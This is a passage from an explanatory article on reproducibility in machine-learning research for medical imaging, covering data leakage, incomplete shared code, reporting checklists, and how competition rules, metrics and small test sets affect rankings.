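Kapoor and Narayanan also re-ran studies that predict civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed complex models were far better than logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Similarly, the 2019 review of clinical prediction models found machine learning ahead only in the comparisons at high risk of bias.

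### Why shared code is not enough

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most reviews examine only the text of papers and so miss errors visible only in the code. Few studies seem to be repeatable, even judged by what authors provide. *Toward improving reproducibility in neuroimaging deep learning studies* (Del Pup and Atzori, 2024) cites one review that rated 9% of medical segmentation studies as reproducible and another that rated 12 of 154 brain-wave papers as easily reproducible.

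Mateus, Volmer and colleagues (2023), in *Image based prognosis in head and neck cancer using convolutional neural networks*, tried to run published code, though for only three studies. All three had used networks to predict the course of head and neck cancer from CT scans. They obtained the public data and code and wrote to the authors. Each paper lacked something they needed for an exact reproduction, usually the preprocessing steps or the random seed. In two of the three, the gaps prevented any reproduction.

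Mateus and colleagues then introduced a smaller network and claimed that it matched or outperformed the earlier ones. But a team that cannot reproduce an earlier model's results cannot be sure it tested that model fairly. The study's external test set also included only eight patients whose cancer had spread, so an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.99.

McDermott and colleagues warn that released code may not run, may leave out critical details, or may produce different results from those in the paper. Suppose a team publishes only the program that defines its network. A reader would still need several other things to check the score:

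- The preprocessing code, with every setting. Del Pup and Atzori give the example of ICLabel, a program that helps remove artifacts from brain-wave recordings. Small changes to its thresholds can drastically alter the power at each frequency.
- The trained weights, without which the reader has to train the network again.
- The list of patients in the training and test sets. Without it, the reader cannot look for leakage.
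- The versions of the software and the type of graphics processor, because both can affect the calculations.

A published random seed helps others reproduce a result, but setting it once at the start of a program may not control every source of randomness. Del Pup and Atzori recommend training the network several times and checking that the starting weights match across runs and that the final weights do too.

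Readers also need the baselines' code to check an outperformance claim. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) recommends publishing that code and the tuning scripts. With only the new model's code, a reader could confirm its score of, say, 0.88, but not whether a baseline reported at 0.86 was implemented and tuned properly.

### Reporting checklists

Several groups have written checklists to make authors report such details. Moassefi, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, asked 11 experts to rate possible items in two rounds of surveys. They measured agreement with a content validity ratio, where N is the number of experts and Nₑ is the number who rate an item favourably:

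ratio = (Nₑ − N/2)/(N/2)

An item needed a ratio of at least 0.59, so at least nine of the 11 experts had to rate it favourably. Nine favourable ratings give a ratio of 0.64, and eight give 0.45.

The final list has 26 items, including preprocessing, software versions, the training procedure and confidence intervals. The experts dropped an item that asked authors to list the images in each split or, for private data, to give the seed used for splitting. Moassefi and colleagues write that the panel considered it neither essential nor relevant, but seven of the 11 experts had rated it favourably on each question (a final ratio of 0.27). The checklist is for authors who cannot share code and data, which makes their splits especially hard to reconstruct.

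The list also has no item on baselines. Authors could complete all 26 items without disclosing whether they copied a competing method's score, re-ran the method or tuned it. Del Pup and Atzori's own 30-item list includes the baseline comparison, the data split and the random seed. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers must argue that their results are free of each type of leakage.

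TRIPOD is a widely used guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items and covers traditional statistics and machine learning. Authors who follow it state whether their data and code are available.

There is little evidence that checklists change what researchers do, but some comes from medical imaging competitions. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 details that organisers should report, and found that organisers had reported a median of 62% of them per task for tasks held up to 2016. In 2018 the MICCAI conference required anyone proposing a competition to fill in at least 90% of a shorter list of 40. Across the 16 proposals, the median filled in was 100% and the minimum was 98%.

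The form made organisers provide the information, but it could not ensure that they followed their plans. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023, two-thirds of them at MICCAI. Of the competitions whose designs had passed peer review, only 40% used the data licence that the conference chairs had approved. Only 40% of all tasks fully documented how annotators were to mark the images. In the earlier study, 34% gave any description of this, so reporting may have improved somewhat, although the two studies used different criteria.

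### Hidden test sets

In a typical competition, the organisers publish training data, keep the correct answers for the test cases secret and score every entry in the same way. No team has to copy a baseline from an earlier paper, and the inventors of each method configure it themselves. Competitions also protect against leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan note that competitors build their models without the held-out test data, whereas ordinary researchers have the whole dataset.

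How secret the test images stay depends on what teams submit. Teams that submit predictions must first receive the images, which a dishonest team could label by hand. If teams submit a program instead, the organisers can run it on images the teams have never seen. Reinke and colleagues found that teams submitted predictions in more than 70% of tasks each year until 2021, but programs or code in 75% of tasks by 2023.

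This protection often ends with the competition, because only 31% of the competitions accepted entries after the official end. In the others, later models cannot be scored on the hidden cases. Researchers may have to make their own test set from the public training data, and any score they quote from the old leaderboard is again a copied baseline.

### How the rules affect the winner

A shared test set does not guarantee a reliable ranking. Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed 150 competitions with 549 tasks. The median task had only 20 test cases. They then recalculated the rankings for 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, changing one choice at a time.

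The choice of metric can change a competition's ranking. Besides the Dice score, many organisers use the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray pixel can make it very large, so a common variant, HD95, uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum. In one task, switching from the Hausdorff distance to HD95 moved the last of ten methods to first place.

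The averaging method also matters. Suppose two methods have the following Dice scores on three patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Method B ranks first by mean score, but method A ranks first by median score, or if the organisers rank the methods on each patient and then average the ranks. A hospital might prefer B because it never fails badly. In the 2015 data, rankings based on the mean were more stable than those based on the median, and averaging the scores before ranking was more stable than ranking each case first.

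Maier-Hein and colleagues measured the effect of the test cases by bootstrapping, with 1,000 resamples for each task. They also compared rankings based on different annotators' outlines, but only four tasks had the data for this, giving 13 pairs of annotators.

| Metric | Tasks with a stable winner | Annotator pairs that produced different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 21% | 15% |
| Hausdorff distance | 11% | 46% |
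| HD95 | 9% | 62% |

Sometimes leaving out one patient was enough to change a competition's result. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could have come first, depending on which single test case the organisers left out.

The rankings can still separate strong methods from weak ones. In the median task scored by Dice, only 15% of the losing teams came first in at least 1% of the resamples. The results are much weaker evidence that the winner is better than the runner-up.

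Teams could also exploit how organisers handled missing results. Some competitions left missing cases out of a team's average, so a team could raise its score by not submitting its worst predictions. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 losing methods would each have won if its team had submitted only its most plausible results and the other teams had changed nothing. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. The researchers do not report that any team did so.

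Competition test sets have since grown, to a median of 102 cases in the study by Reinke and colleagues, about five times as many as before. If the cases vary as much as before, the random error in an average score would be a little less than half as large. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free software that can display the remaining uncertainty. The competition studies, this toolkit and the 2025 study of MICCAI papers come from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent sources. But anyone with the scores for each case can check the arithmetic behind an unstable ranking.

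### Which patients the competitions represent

Winning a competition shows that a method did well on the patients in the organisers' data, who may differ from those in most hospitals. Reinke and colleagues found that 70% of the competition tasks included data from the United States, while 1.3% included data from South America and 1.0% from Africa. The median task used data from a single centre. Only 30% of tasks reported the patients' sex and 5% gave a sufficiently detailed age distribution, so readers often cannot tell whether the results apply to their own patients.

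The choice of scans is also skewed toward MRI, the most common type, which was used in 35% of tasks. Relative to how often US doctors order MRI, CT and ultrasound for older adults, MRI appeared 4.4 times as often as expected and ultrasound about a fifth as often. A method's rank on MRI scans is weak evidence of how well it would do on ultrasound, the main diagnostic tool in many poorer regions.

Data can be hard to access even when it is officially public. Organisers described 81% of the datasets as publicly available, but 38% required registration and 20% required the organisers' approval. Approval can become impossible to get once the responsible researchers leave their institution. Reinke and colleagues cite clinical epidemiology research in which authors who promised data on request rarely supplied it.

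Licences cause further uncertainty. Reinke and colleagues found problems with the licence or access conditions in 80% of the 398 tasks whose terms could be interpreted. Some were minor, such as having to register for a dataset with a restrictive licence, which is often legitimate. More serious problems were conflicting licences in different places (20%) and no licence (16%). The classification is not a legal judgment, but a cautious research team might avoid such data, which would leave fewer people to re-run the baselines.

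### What first place leaves open

Competitions rank complete systems, so they rarely show why one system beat another. A team with more graphics processors can train a larger network, try more settings and combine more models. Teams may also train on different data. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 85% of competition tasks did not specify whether competitors could add outside data to the training set.

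Maier-Hein and colleagues also note that how a team augments its training images often affects performance much more than the network's design. To show that a new type of layer was responsible for a win, the winner would need a test like the one Isensee and colleagues ran on U-Mamba. Competitions do little to reward such tests. Maier-Hein and colleagues cite a warning from machine learning researchers that the emphasis on winning encourages tuning on large machines rather than controlled studies.

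Competition organisers could make comparisons of designs fairer by limiting computing time, fixing the training data or ranking single networks separately from combinations of networks. However, these rules might exclude the system that works best in practice.

The tasks are often narrow. Segmentation made up 39% of tasks in the 2025 study, although doctors rarely outline structures by hand in routine care. They mostly use outlines as an intermediate step, for example to measure a volume, so a higher Dice score might not change any treatment. Reinke and colleagues suspect that organisers often choose problems that are easy to measure or that already have data.

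Some competitions have led to useful products. The mammography system MammoScreen grew out of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, and the US Food and Drug Administration later cleared it for clinical use. Its developers first had to turn a competition entry into a product, and Reinke and colleagues stress that clinical use also requires rigorous testing on outside data and integration into hospital routines.
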